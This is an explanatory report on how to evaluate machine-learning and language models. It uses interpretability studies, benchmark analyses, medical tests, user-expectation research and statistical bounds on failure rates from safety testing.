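| Implementation | Which parts of the network carry out those steps? | Record the activity of neurons; alter parts and see what changes | What an altered network will do, or whether two networks will behave alike |

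One computational-level method is to check a model's answers against the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. GPT-4's estimates systematically broke rules of this kind, so its estimate may depend on whether a user asks about the event or its opposite.

Algorithmic-level methods often borrow from psychology. Ku and colleagues describe models that answer questions about pictures and are very good at finding an object with a unique feature. They do worse when only a combination of features identifies the object, such as a red circle among red squares and blue circles, and worse still as more objects are added. People make similar errors when they must take in many objects at once, which suggests that the models process the objects together and mix up their features. If so, we can expect errors on any crowded picture whose objects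 share features.

At the implementation level, researchers can use activation patching, which replaces the activity at one place in a network to test what that place does. Recording activity without changing it shows what information the network contains, but not whether the network uses that information.

### Where a test score belongs

A test score describes a model at the computational level. He et al. give three claims that someone might make about a language model's grammar. The first is that the model can complete sentences grammatically. The second is that it finds the subject, then works out whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. The third is that a certain set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. High accuracy on a grammar test supports only the first claim, and only for sentences like those in the test.

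Even at the computational level, a score describes a model only partly, because the problem that shaped the model may differ from the one its developers intended, as it did for Model B.

### Predicting difficulty from the training objective

The weights of many leading language models are secret, but the general form of their training is well known. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used it to predict which inputs these models would find hard. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word in text from the internet. The researchers expected this to affect the model even in tasks that seem to have nothing to do with word prediction. They made three predictions:

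- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare tasks of the same complexity.
- They will do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text.
- They will sometimes do better when the input is a likely piece of text, but this effect will be weaker.

The argument about likely answers uses Bayes' rule. A model that continues a text looks for the output with the highest probability given the input, and

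$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The last factor is how common the output is in general. This shouldn't matter when only one output is possible. In a shift cipher, for example, each letter stands for the one a fixed number of places earlier in the alphabet, so a coded message has one correct decoding, and $P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})$ is zero for every other sentence. But a trained network only approximates these probabilities, so it gives wrong sentences a little probability too.

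Suppose the network estimates that the coded message is 60 times as probable under the correct sentence as under a wrong one. If both sentences are equally common in ordinary text, the correct one is favored 60 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common, it is favored 100 to 60. McCoy and colleagues' argument is about the problem, so it should apply whatever steps a network uses to solve it approximately. They don't claim that language models calculate these two factors.

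They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. To vary how likely the sentences were, they started with 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words of the new sentences. GPT-4's results on five tasks include the following. (The figures for counting are from Ku and colleagues' summary.)

| Task | Accuracy in the likely or common case | Accuracy in the unlikely or rare case |
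|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-letter shift | 51% (likely answer) | 13% (unlikely answer) |
| Reverse the order of some words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
| Count the letters in a list | 97% (the answer is 30) | 17% (the answer is 29) |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game | 42% (usual rules) | 23% (rare variant of the rules) |
| Encode with a 13-letter shift | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |

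On a test with equal numbers of likely and unlikely messages, GPT-4 would decode 32% of them correctly. Without the analysis of the training objective, a tester might not think to split the messages by how likely they are.

The errors fit the explanation too. Shifts of 13 letters are common online, where people use them to hide spoilers, and shifts of 12 are over 100 times rarer. Given a message with a shift of 12 that decodes to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The answer is fluent English and has little to do with the coded letters.

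These results also show that GPT-4 was not reliably shifting each letter back by the right number of places. That procedure works equally well for any message, but GPT-4's accuracy depended on the message. Poor spelling doesn't explain the errors, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some inputs are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't handle them. In their 2024 paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems in steps before answering. It was much better than the earlier models at rare tasks, but its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

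The effect of a task's rarity had become harder to see. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much less common task, with 99.9% accuracy. But it produced far more text in its hidden reasoning for the second letters. On sorting, a gap between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order appeared only when every word began with the letter "i", which made the task harder. When a model scores nearly 100% on two kinds of input, a tester can look for a difference by making the items harder or comparing the amount of reasoning.

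The scores are from 2023 and 2024 and aren't a guide to current models, many of which can also run a short program to decode a cipher. The method is still useful, but it predicts only which inputs will be harder, not how much harder. It also has to account for all of a model's training, and newer models receive a good deal of training on tasks other than predicting internet text.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) measures a model's preferences more directly than earlier research. It asks the model which shift produced a coded text designed to give no evidence for any particular shift, so the answers should reflect only the model's preferences.

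### Two procedures for the same sums

Analysing the training objective can't distinguish networks that share one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined how much such networks can differ inside. They trained small transformers, the design behind most language models, to do modular addition. This is how hours add on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, but their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12. Some networks had ordinary attention, which adjusts how much each part of the input counts, and others had fixed attention.

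Network A has fixed attention and Network B has ordinary attention. Both get every sum right, and both place the numbers around a circle, so that number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. On an ordinary clock face, $w$ is 30 degrees. The two networks then follow different procedures.

Network B uses a procedure that earlier researchers had discovered and that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock:

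1. Add the angles of the two numbers by multiplying their coordinates, since $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$, with a similar formula for the sine.
2. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

Network A uses a procedure they call the Pizza:

1. Find the midpoint between the two numbers' points.
2. Work out which line through the centre of the circle the midpoint lies on. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 8 + 8 both make 4, and their midpoints lie on the line from 2 to 8. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.
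3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos w(a+b-c)$.

The Pizza needs absolute values, which simple network layers can compute easily, instead of multiplication, for which Network B uses attention. But the extra factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, is a weakness. On a clock face it works out as follows:

| Sum | Score for the right answer with the Clock | Score for the right answer with the Pizza |
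|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, and so are 2 and 8, so the midpoint of each pair is the centre. The Pizza therefore can't distinguish the two pairs, although the first sums to 8 and the second to 10.

With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Network A compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all circles but one, Network A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got no sums right at certain distances between the two numbers. With three circles, Network A was 91.4% accurate and Network B was still 100% accurate. Knowing the procedure therefore makes it possible to predict which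 sums a damaged network will get wrong, which can't be done from a score of 100% alone.

In this case, a tester can see a difference without examining the network's internals if they record the score of each possible answer, not only the answer the network gives. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the scores of right answers vary among pairs that are the same distance apart, as a fraction of how much they vary overall. This ratio is 0.17 for Network A, whose scores depend mostly on distance, and 0.85 for Network B.

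The two procedures don't cover all the networks. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Zhong and colleagues leave most of the others unexplained. Modular addition has no new domain to test, since there are only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. The experiment shows that perfect accuracy doesn't determine which procedure a network uses, but not how often such differences matter outside the training domain.

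### What separates the BERT copies inside

The 100 BERT copies trained by McCoy and colleagues had nearly the same in-domain accuracy but very different accuracy on HANS, the challenge set for shortcuts such as word overlap. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for a difference in their weights. The method is to mix the weights of two copies, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, in varying proportions, and measure the loss $L$ of each mixture on in-domain data. If two copies work in much the same way, we might expect the mixtures to work about as well as they do. The height of the barrier between two copies is the most by which a mixture's loss exceeds the weighted average of theirs:

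$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five copies that did best and the five that did worst on the HANS items where word overlap gives the wrong answer. Copies within each group mixed well with each other, but mixing one of the best with one of the worst usually produced a barrier.

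Without using HANS, they then sorted all the copies into two clusters based on the largest barrier along any stretch of the path between each pair.

| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster (12 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Average in-domain accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average HANS accuracy where word overlap misleads | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The copies in the smaller cluster seem to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while those in the larger one seem to use some grammar. Copies that did well on the HANS items where the misleading cue is a complete grammatical unit tended to be in the smaller cluster. A model that ignores grammar can't be misled by grammatical units, so the higher scores probably came from a cruder rule.

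The clusters explain only part of the variation. Within the larger cluster, accuracy on the word-overlap items had a standard deviation of 11 points. The clusters also differed by half a point in in-domain accuracy, about 2.5 standard deviations of the larger cluster's scores, so a tester could have learned something from the small differences in ordinary test scores. In a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning, in-domain scores separated the clusters even more clearly than the challenge set did.

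The result may also be specific to BERT. RoBERTa, which has the same design but longer initial training, formed no clear clusters. Earlier studies of image networks mostly found no barriers, at least after matching corresponding neurons.

Barriers don't show where in the network the copies differ. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* by joining the first layers of one copy to the remaining layers of another and testing the combination on in-domain data. They used the ten copies that did best on the word-overlap items and the ten that did worst, which gave 190 pairs.

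Almost any two copies worked together if the join came early. If more than three quarters of the layers came from the first copy, joining a good copy to a bad one lowered accuracy considerably, while joining two of the same type hardly lowered it. A statistical comparison of the layers' activity on the same sentences also showed the difference in the later layers. The copies therefore seem to extract similar information from a sentence but use it differently in those layers.

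This fits one of two explanations for BERT's failures that *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) compares. BERT may lack the grammatical information it needs, or it may have the information but not learn from its training examples to use it for the task. If BERT has the information, a few extra training examples of one grammatical construction should also help with others; otherwise, BERT would have to learn each construction separately. Extra examples did make BERT more robust, but the benefit did not carry over to every construction, so BERT may have lacked the information for some.

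### Predicting behaviour before testing it

An internal difference between two groups of models is easier to find when you already know which group did better. Brown and colleagues chose their groups by HANS score and did not try to recover them from the internal measurements alone. Juneja and colleagues came closer to prediction by forming their clusters from in-domain data, and they found a strong relation to HANS accuracy using only the training data. But they still needed HANS to tell which cluster relied on word overlap. Without a challenge set, a developer would have learned that there were two kinds of copy, but not which kind to use.

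The best evidence for prediction comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained hundreds of transformers on simple artificial tasks in which several rules give perfect in-domain accuracy but different answers elsewhere. The attention patterns on in-domain inputs predicted which rule each network would follow on out-of-domain inputs.

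However, the attention patterns did not necessarily cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers disabled parts of the networks, they found that a pattern could even suppress the rule it predicted. Similarly, fire engines are good evidence of a fire, although their crews are there to put it out. An internal sign can therefore be useful for predicting a behaviour even if it is misleading as an explanation, and removing the sign may not remove the behaviour.

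Li and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. They knew the possible rules in advance and could train as many networks as they needed to check the link between pattern and rule. A hospital that has bought one network for reading scans doesn't know the possible rules and can't train all the networks needed for such a check. Before the hospital could use this method, someone would have to show that a comparable pattern indicates which rule a network of that kind has learned.

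Attention patterns can also mislead. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that a network's output can be completely independent of its attention patterns, because setting the final layer's weights to zero makes the output the same whatever the attention does. Nobody would use that network, but the researchers also trained transformers on sequences of matching brackets, and some with over 90% validation accuracy had readable but misleading attention patterns. An attention pattern that makes sense to a person is therefore a hypothesis to test on new inputs.

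### Disordered representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that good outputs can hide badly organised internal representations. The researchers compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others in the usual way to draw the same pictures.

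The bred and trained networks produced nearly identical pictures but represented them differently. In the bred networks, individual neurons tended to represent meaningful parts of the picture, and changing one weight could alter one feature, such as how far the skull's mouth was open. In the trained networks, the same feature was often spread over unrelated pieces, and changing a weight tended to distort the picture arbitrarily. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have similar problems and that this limits how well they deal with new situations.

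The comparison shows that the same output can come from very different representations. The idea that this matters outside the training domain is still a hypothesis. A network that draws one picture has no new inputs of the usual kind, and the bred networks' very different history makes it hard to say what produced their tidier structure. Testing the hypothesis would require networks with equal in-domain accuracy, a measure of disorder taken in advance, and labelled data from a new domain.

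### Several explanations for one network

An explanation of a network's internals can fit well and still be wrong. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle of Network A, which uses the Pizza, the Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in the network's scores, while the Pizza formula accounted for 99%. Someone who knew only the Clock might have thought 75% was a fairly good result.

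More than one explanation can also be right. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks follow the same procedure if we describe them more abstractly. The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

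In these networks, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, for example about every fourth number. One group's response leaves many possible answers, but several groups with different intervals together leave only one. Both types of network narrow down the answer this way, although they combine the two inputs differently. Whether they use "the same procedure" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The more abstract description explains why both get the sums right, but only the detailed one predicts that Network A will have trouble with nearly opposite numbers.

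If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and network change that matters, a tester doesn't have to choose between them. Otherwise, the best test is a case where their predictions differ. For the Clock and the Pizza, this could be a pair of numbers nearly opposite each other on a circle, with only that circle left in the network. For an image network, it could be a picture in which the animal and the background suggest different answers. An explanation that fits everything observed so far but yields no such case adds little to the test results.

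### Why each level needs the others

The 100 BERT copies had the same objective, data and design, so an analysis of the objective would give the same prediction for all of them. Telling them apart required testing their behaviour and comparing their weights. But the weights alone did not show that one cluster relied on word overlap. Similarly, He et al. point out that a complete map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how it behaves.

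Findings at one level can also narrow the possibilities at another, which He and colleagues call constraints between levels. For example, GPT-4's sensitivity to likely sentences, which the researchers predicted from its training objective, rules out a reliable letter-by-letter procedure. In the other direction, a network's design affects which procedure it is likely to learn. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention in their networks, those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock and those with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza.

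The boundaries between levels are not always clear. Ku and colleagues note that the algorithmic and implementation levels are hard to separate in neural networks, because there is no program that we could read apart from the weights. It is usually more important to state exactly what a claim predicts than to settle which level it belongs to.

### When looking inside is worth the cost

For most questions about a model, testing its behaviour takes fewer resources than analysing its internals. Comparing all pairs of the 100 BERT copies took 114 hours of GPU computing, whereas running each copy once on a challenge set is quick and gives a more direct answer. Internal analysis also takes skilled people's time and requires access to the weights, which buyers of many commercial models don't have. Those buyers can still analyse the training objective and study patterns in the model's answers.

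A reasonable rule is to look inside a model only if two explanations of its behaviour fit all the test results, they predict different behaviour on inputs that matter, and a labelled sample of those inputs is impossible to get or would cost more than the internal analysis. These conditions are most likely to hold for rare emergencies, situations that haven't occurred yet, and failures too dangerous to provoke in a test.

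The analysis should also be able to change a decision. If it costs $C$ and has probability $q$ of preventing a mistake that would cost $M$, it is worth doing when $qM > C$. For example, if the analysis would cost $20,000 and choosing the wrong model would cost $500,000, the analysis is worth doing if it has more than a 4% chance of preventing the wrong choice. But if 400 labelled scans from the new hospital would cost $4,000 and be at least as likely to prevent it, the developer should buy the scans instead.

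The estimate of $q$ should be low if nobody has shown that the internal measurement predicts behaviour in similar models. A developer who goes ahead anyway should write down what the analysis predicts for particular inputs and check at least a few of those predictions. For example, if the analysis suggests that a network identifies pneumonia by a hospital's metal token, the developer can easily cover the token in 50 scans and see whether the network's answers change.

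## Testing language models and agents with no clear training domain

The tumour network in WILDS has a clear training domain. Its training slides came from three hospitals, so slides from any other hospital are out-of-domain. People outside the company that develops a leading language model usually can't tell where the model's training domain ends, because the company trains it on a large share of the public internet and on other material, often without publishing a list. A question about knee surgery could be unlike anything in that material, or it could appear there many times along with the answer.

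The training data also change from version to version. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised data, such as practice environments for particular industries. A task outside one model's training data may therefore be covered by its successor's. Epoch AI adds that we don't know what counts as unusual for these models, because we don't know what was in their training data.

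Testers can still ask whether a test item's date, source or kind of task is new to a model, and they have a substitute for an out-of-domain test for each of the three.

### Substitutes for an out-of-domain test

The simplest substitute for an out-of-domain test is a set of items written after the model's training ended, which the model can't have memorised. But new items can closely resemble old ones. For example, this year's school maths problems are much like last year's, so a high score on them is closer to an in-domain result than an out-of-domain one. An agent with web access may also look up the answers, and the items stop being new once a developer trains the next model.

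New items can also be harder than old ones, which makes a drop in accuracy ambiguous. An older model can help estimate how much of the drop comes from difficulty. Suppose a model trained before either of two sets of items appeared gets 60% right on the spring set and 55% on the autumn set. A newer model, whose training ended in the summer, gets 80% and 65%. The older model's 5-point drop suggests that the autumn items are harder. The newer model dropped by 15 points, so exposure to the spring items could explain about 10 of them, assuming the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points.

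Another option is to use private test items. For *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yuan and colleagues collected 203 unpublished cases from eight hospitals to test bone and joint medicine, so that the answers would not be in any model's training data. They later released the dataset, so other researchers can check it, but developers can also train on it. If they had kept it private, outsiders would have had to trust the answer key, and the audits of programming benchmarks found many faults in published answer keys. Publishing some items and holding back the rest is a reasonable compromise, although even private items may closely resemble public ones.

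Testers can also build environments meant to be unfamiliar, such as the puzzle games without instructions in ARC-AGI-3. A model can't succeed there by recalling a published solution. But developers can build similar games for training once they know the format, and scores on such games can depend heavily on the harness. It is also unclear what success at an unfamiliar game implies about other tasks, such as drafting contracts.

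The last substitute is to estimate how far each item is from known training material. If the developer has published the training data, testers can search them for close copies of each item and compare accuracy on items with and without one. Otherwise they have to guess, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) did in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how unusual each item was, on a scale they call atypicality. These ratings are judgements about what is common, so they can't confirm that an item was absent from the training data. Small distances can matter too, since many models in GSM-Symbolic did worse when only names and numbers changed.

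Evaluators can combine these methods, for example by writing private test items after training has ended. But none of the methods can establish that a model has never been trained on a certain kind of task.

### One index for many benchmarks

There is a fair amount of evidence that a model that is good at most things tends to be good at everything, so it may not matter much which tasks are new. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

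Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's index into an expected score. The expected scores match the real ones well.

Epoch AI also applied principal component analysis to the scores, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, then further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it behaves like a measure of general capability.

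Epoch AI jokingly named the second component "Claudiness" and found it only borderline significant compared with components from random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The five highest were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

The evidence for a single factor has some weaknesses. Many of the correlations are based on few models, and a wide range of release dates raises them. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, which is weak evidence of how two models from the same month compare. Missing scores in the principal component analysis were also filled in using those of similar models, which probably made the benchmarks look more alike. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one earlier study, from 2023, found three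 factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one.

Even if the factor is real, it could be explained in two ways. Models may have one underlying ability that improves performance on all tasks, or they may have many separate abilities that rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Both explanations predict the same benchmark scores, but they make different predictions about a task that no developer has worked on. A model with a high index should do well on that task if there is one underlying ability, but there is no particular reason to expect this if the abilities are separate.

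Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for separate abilities. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. An uncontaminated benchmark for something unusual would be a better test, but building one requires knowing what is unusual, which was the original problem.

The index is a sensible place to start for someone choosing one model for many ordinary tasks, but it can't show which tasks that model will fail.

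### Predicting success item by item

An average is no help in deciding which of two questions a model is more likely to get right. Zhou and colleagues try to do better by describing what each item demands. Their method, called ADeLe, has four steps:

1. Rate each item on 18 scales from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two are atypicality and volume. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.
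2. Run a model on the items and record which ones it gets right.
3. Estimate the model's ability on each scale, which is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
4. Train a simple statistical predictor to estimate the model's chance of success from an item's ratings.

The researchers tested 15 language models on 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated the items, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample of them.

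The results help to explain why some studies find that language models can reason and others find that they can't. One of the models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, had very different scores on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.5% | Little reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning than GSM8K |
| GPQA (science questions) | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but more scientific knowledge |
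| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning at levels around 4 and sometimes 5 |

The model's quantitative reasoning ability was about 4.5. A typical GSM8K item demands only level 2, while many of the hard olympiad problems are near the model's limit. Whether someone concludes that the model "can reason" would therefore depend mostly on which benchmark they picked.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check construct validity. They required a benchmark to cover a wide range of levels on the abilities it claims to measure and to require little of any other ability. None of the 20 benchmarks met both requirements. A test of medical calculation, for example, depended mainly on whether the model could find the relevant details in the text.

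The predictor's AUC is the probability that it rates a random item the model got right above a random item the model got wrong. Predicting the model's average accuracy for every item gives an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The predictor's AUC was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 for entire benchmarks left out. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks.

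A description of the questions' demands carries over to new benchmarks better than their wording does. An AUC of 0.75 still means the predictor orders one pair in four wrongly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint of the study that the decline on new benchmarks was larger for reasoning models, the newest type in the study (0.05 to 0.11), than for the others (0.01 to 0.06). The benchmarks also had few items hard enough to challenge the most accurate of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, which got 84% of all items right.

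Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, says in its summary, *ADeLe*, that the method predicts the performance of models such as GPT-4o on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure may come from the preprint, which reports an AUC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, but an AUC is not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o got 71% of the items right, so always predicting success would have been correct 71% of the time.

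ADeLe is compatible with Epoch AI's index. The index summarises differences between models, while ADeLe predicts which items a particular model will fail. A buyer could use the index to make a shortlist, then rate a sample of their own tasks with ADeLe to see whether the tasks require abilities in which the shortlisted models are weak.

### Exam scores and realistic work

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on tests of medical knowledge, mostly in the style of licensing exams, but 45% to 69% on tests that imitate clinical practice.

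These ranges come from different models, tasks and scoring rules, so the gap between them does not measure how much accuracy any one model loses. HealthBench, one of the practice tests, scores conversations by criteria that physicians wrote, so 60% there is not comparable with 60% on a multiple-choice exam. Gong and colleagues cite a study with a closer comparison, in which models' diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% with a written case summary to 62.7% when the information came out over several turns of a conversation with a patient.

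The Bones and Joints benchmark of Wang and colleagues covers both kinds of test within one specialty. It has 230 multiple-choice questions from Chinese professional exams and 1,015 questions about 203 hospital cases. On the exam questions, GPT-4o got 86.8% of those about medical knowledge right and 95.0% of those that describe a patient. When it had to write its own diagnosis or treatment plan from a real patient's notes and scans, its accuracy was below 60%, and no other model that could read images did better than that.

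Several things changed at once between these tests. The exam questions had five options to choose from, needed no images and came from existing question banks, which may have been in the training data. Two other results suggest that images were a large part of the problem. Models got only 20% to 40% right on multiple-choice questions about scans, where guessing would get 20%. And when text-only models received a radiologist's written report instead of the scan, the best of them, MedGPT, got 83.3% of the diagnoses right. (The radiologist had already done some of the work in that case.)

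Wang and colleagues also paired patients' notes with scans of the wrong body part, such as a knee injury history with a shoulder scan. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed the mismatch in 35.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 8.8%. The models relied mostly on the text, a shortcut that works as long as the notes and the scan agree.

The image-reading models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The review *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery* reports results for 412 orthopaedic exam questions. GPT-5 answered 79.8% of the text-only questions and 71.6% of those with images correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.2% and 74.2%. Overall, both did slightly better than doctors in their fifth year of specialist training. But this was another exam, so the results don't show whether the gap between exams and real cases has closed.

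Under30CEO reports that GDPx, a more recent test from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives agents long professional assignments in simulated workplaces in eleven fields, with a default limit of eight hours per task. One task requires searching about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. The best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly all models scored 0% in finance and law. The test included recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so old technology does not explain the low scores, though safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity.

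Long tasks can produce low scores even when each step is fairly easy for the model. If a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent and never corrected, it will complete the whole task in $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of attempts. Zhou and colleagues include volume among their scales for a similar reason. Ten simple sums scored as one item are harder than one sum, although they need no more mathematical ability. The 12% score is accurate for someone who wants to hand over the entire task, but it could greatly understate how useful the model is to someone who will check each step.

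### What people infer from one answer

If a person passes a medical exam, we can usually assume that they can do basic arithmetic and tell a knee from a shoulder. People seem to make similar assumptions about language models. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies these assumptions and compares them with what models can do.

Participants in an online survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, and the researchers collected 18,972 responses. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a BERT model during the survey to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and showed more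 of those.

The final BERT model predicted the changes with an AUC of 0.81. It predicted that people would revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). When a model got an easy question wrong, people doubted that it could answer a hard one, but a right answer to an easy question had little effect.

Real models did not always match these expectations. Llama-2 70B, for instance, correctly answered an economics question about income and saving. This made people more confident that it could do a short calculation with negative numbers, but it got the calculation wrong. It also solved a problem that required keeping track of football players as they swapped positions, but failed an almost identical one.

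Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models with the expectations that BERT predicted. If $b$ is the expected chance of a right answer, and $y$ is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for a question is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

The first term rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. A larger $\alpha$ means that errors do more harm, so a sensible user relies on the model only if $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. When that threshold was 50%, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 after scaling to a maximum of 1. When it was 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, below the 0.392 of Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model.

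That last difference is small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order of the models at the strictest threshold is uncertain. The models are also old, and people's expectations have probably changed with experience. The more lasting result is theoretical. If people choose which questions $x$ to give to a model $f$, its accuracy in use is

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

where $t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $h(x\mid f)$ is the share of use that goes to question $x$. Because this share depends on the model, a better model can have lower accuracy in use. For example, Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Users notice the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. They assume that the second model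 can do all three subjects. If they use it equally for each, it is right 67% of the time.

A published score can mislead people just as a single impressive answer can. A hospital manager who reads that a model got 95% on an exam may give it tasks that any doctor with that score could do. The score is no evidence of how well the model would do those tasks, but a higher score may lead the manager to hand over more of them.

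### Safety tests and rare failures

The result of a safety test is also usually an average over prompts that somebody chose. If a model refuses 98% of 1,000 harmful requests, with 50 requests of each of 20 kinds, the 20 failures could be spread evenly, one per kind. They could also all be of one kind, in which case the model refused only 60% of those requests. People who want harmful help will look for requests that work, so they will make more requests of that kind. Worst-group accuracy is therefore often more relevant than the average for safety tests.

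Suppose instead that the model had no failures at all. As with the subgroup in which a model got 0 of 50 items right, we can calculate an upper limit. It is the failure rate $r$ at which $n$ independent trials would show no failures only 5% of the time:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in a million similar uses |
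|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So a thousand trials without a failure are compatible with up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. For a model that millions of people use every day, 1,000 trials are a small test. A failure rate of 0.3% also gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, that person has about a 50% chance of success within 231 attempts and a 95% chance within 1,000.

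The calculation requires independent trials. If testers run 100 prompts ten times each, and the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, they have the equivalent of 100 trials and the limit is 3%. The prompts must also be new. If the developer retrained the model on every failure until none of the 1,000 prompts caused one, the absence of failures is partly due to the retraining, and the formula no longer applies.

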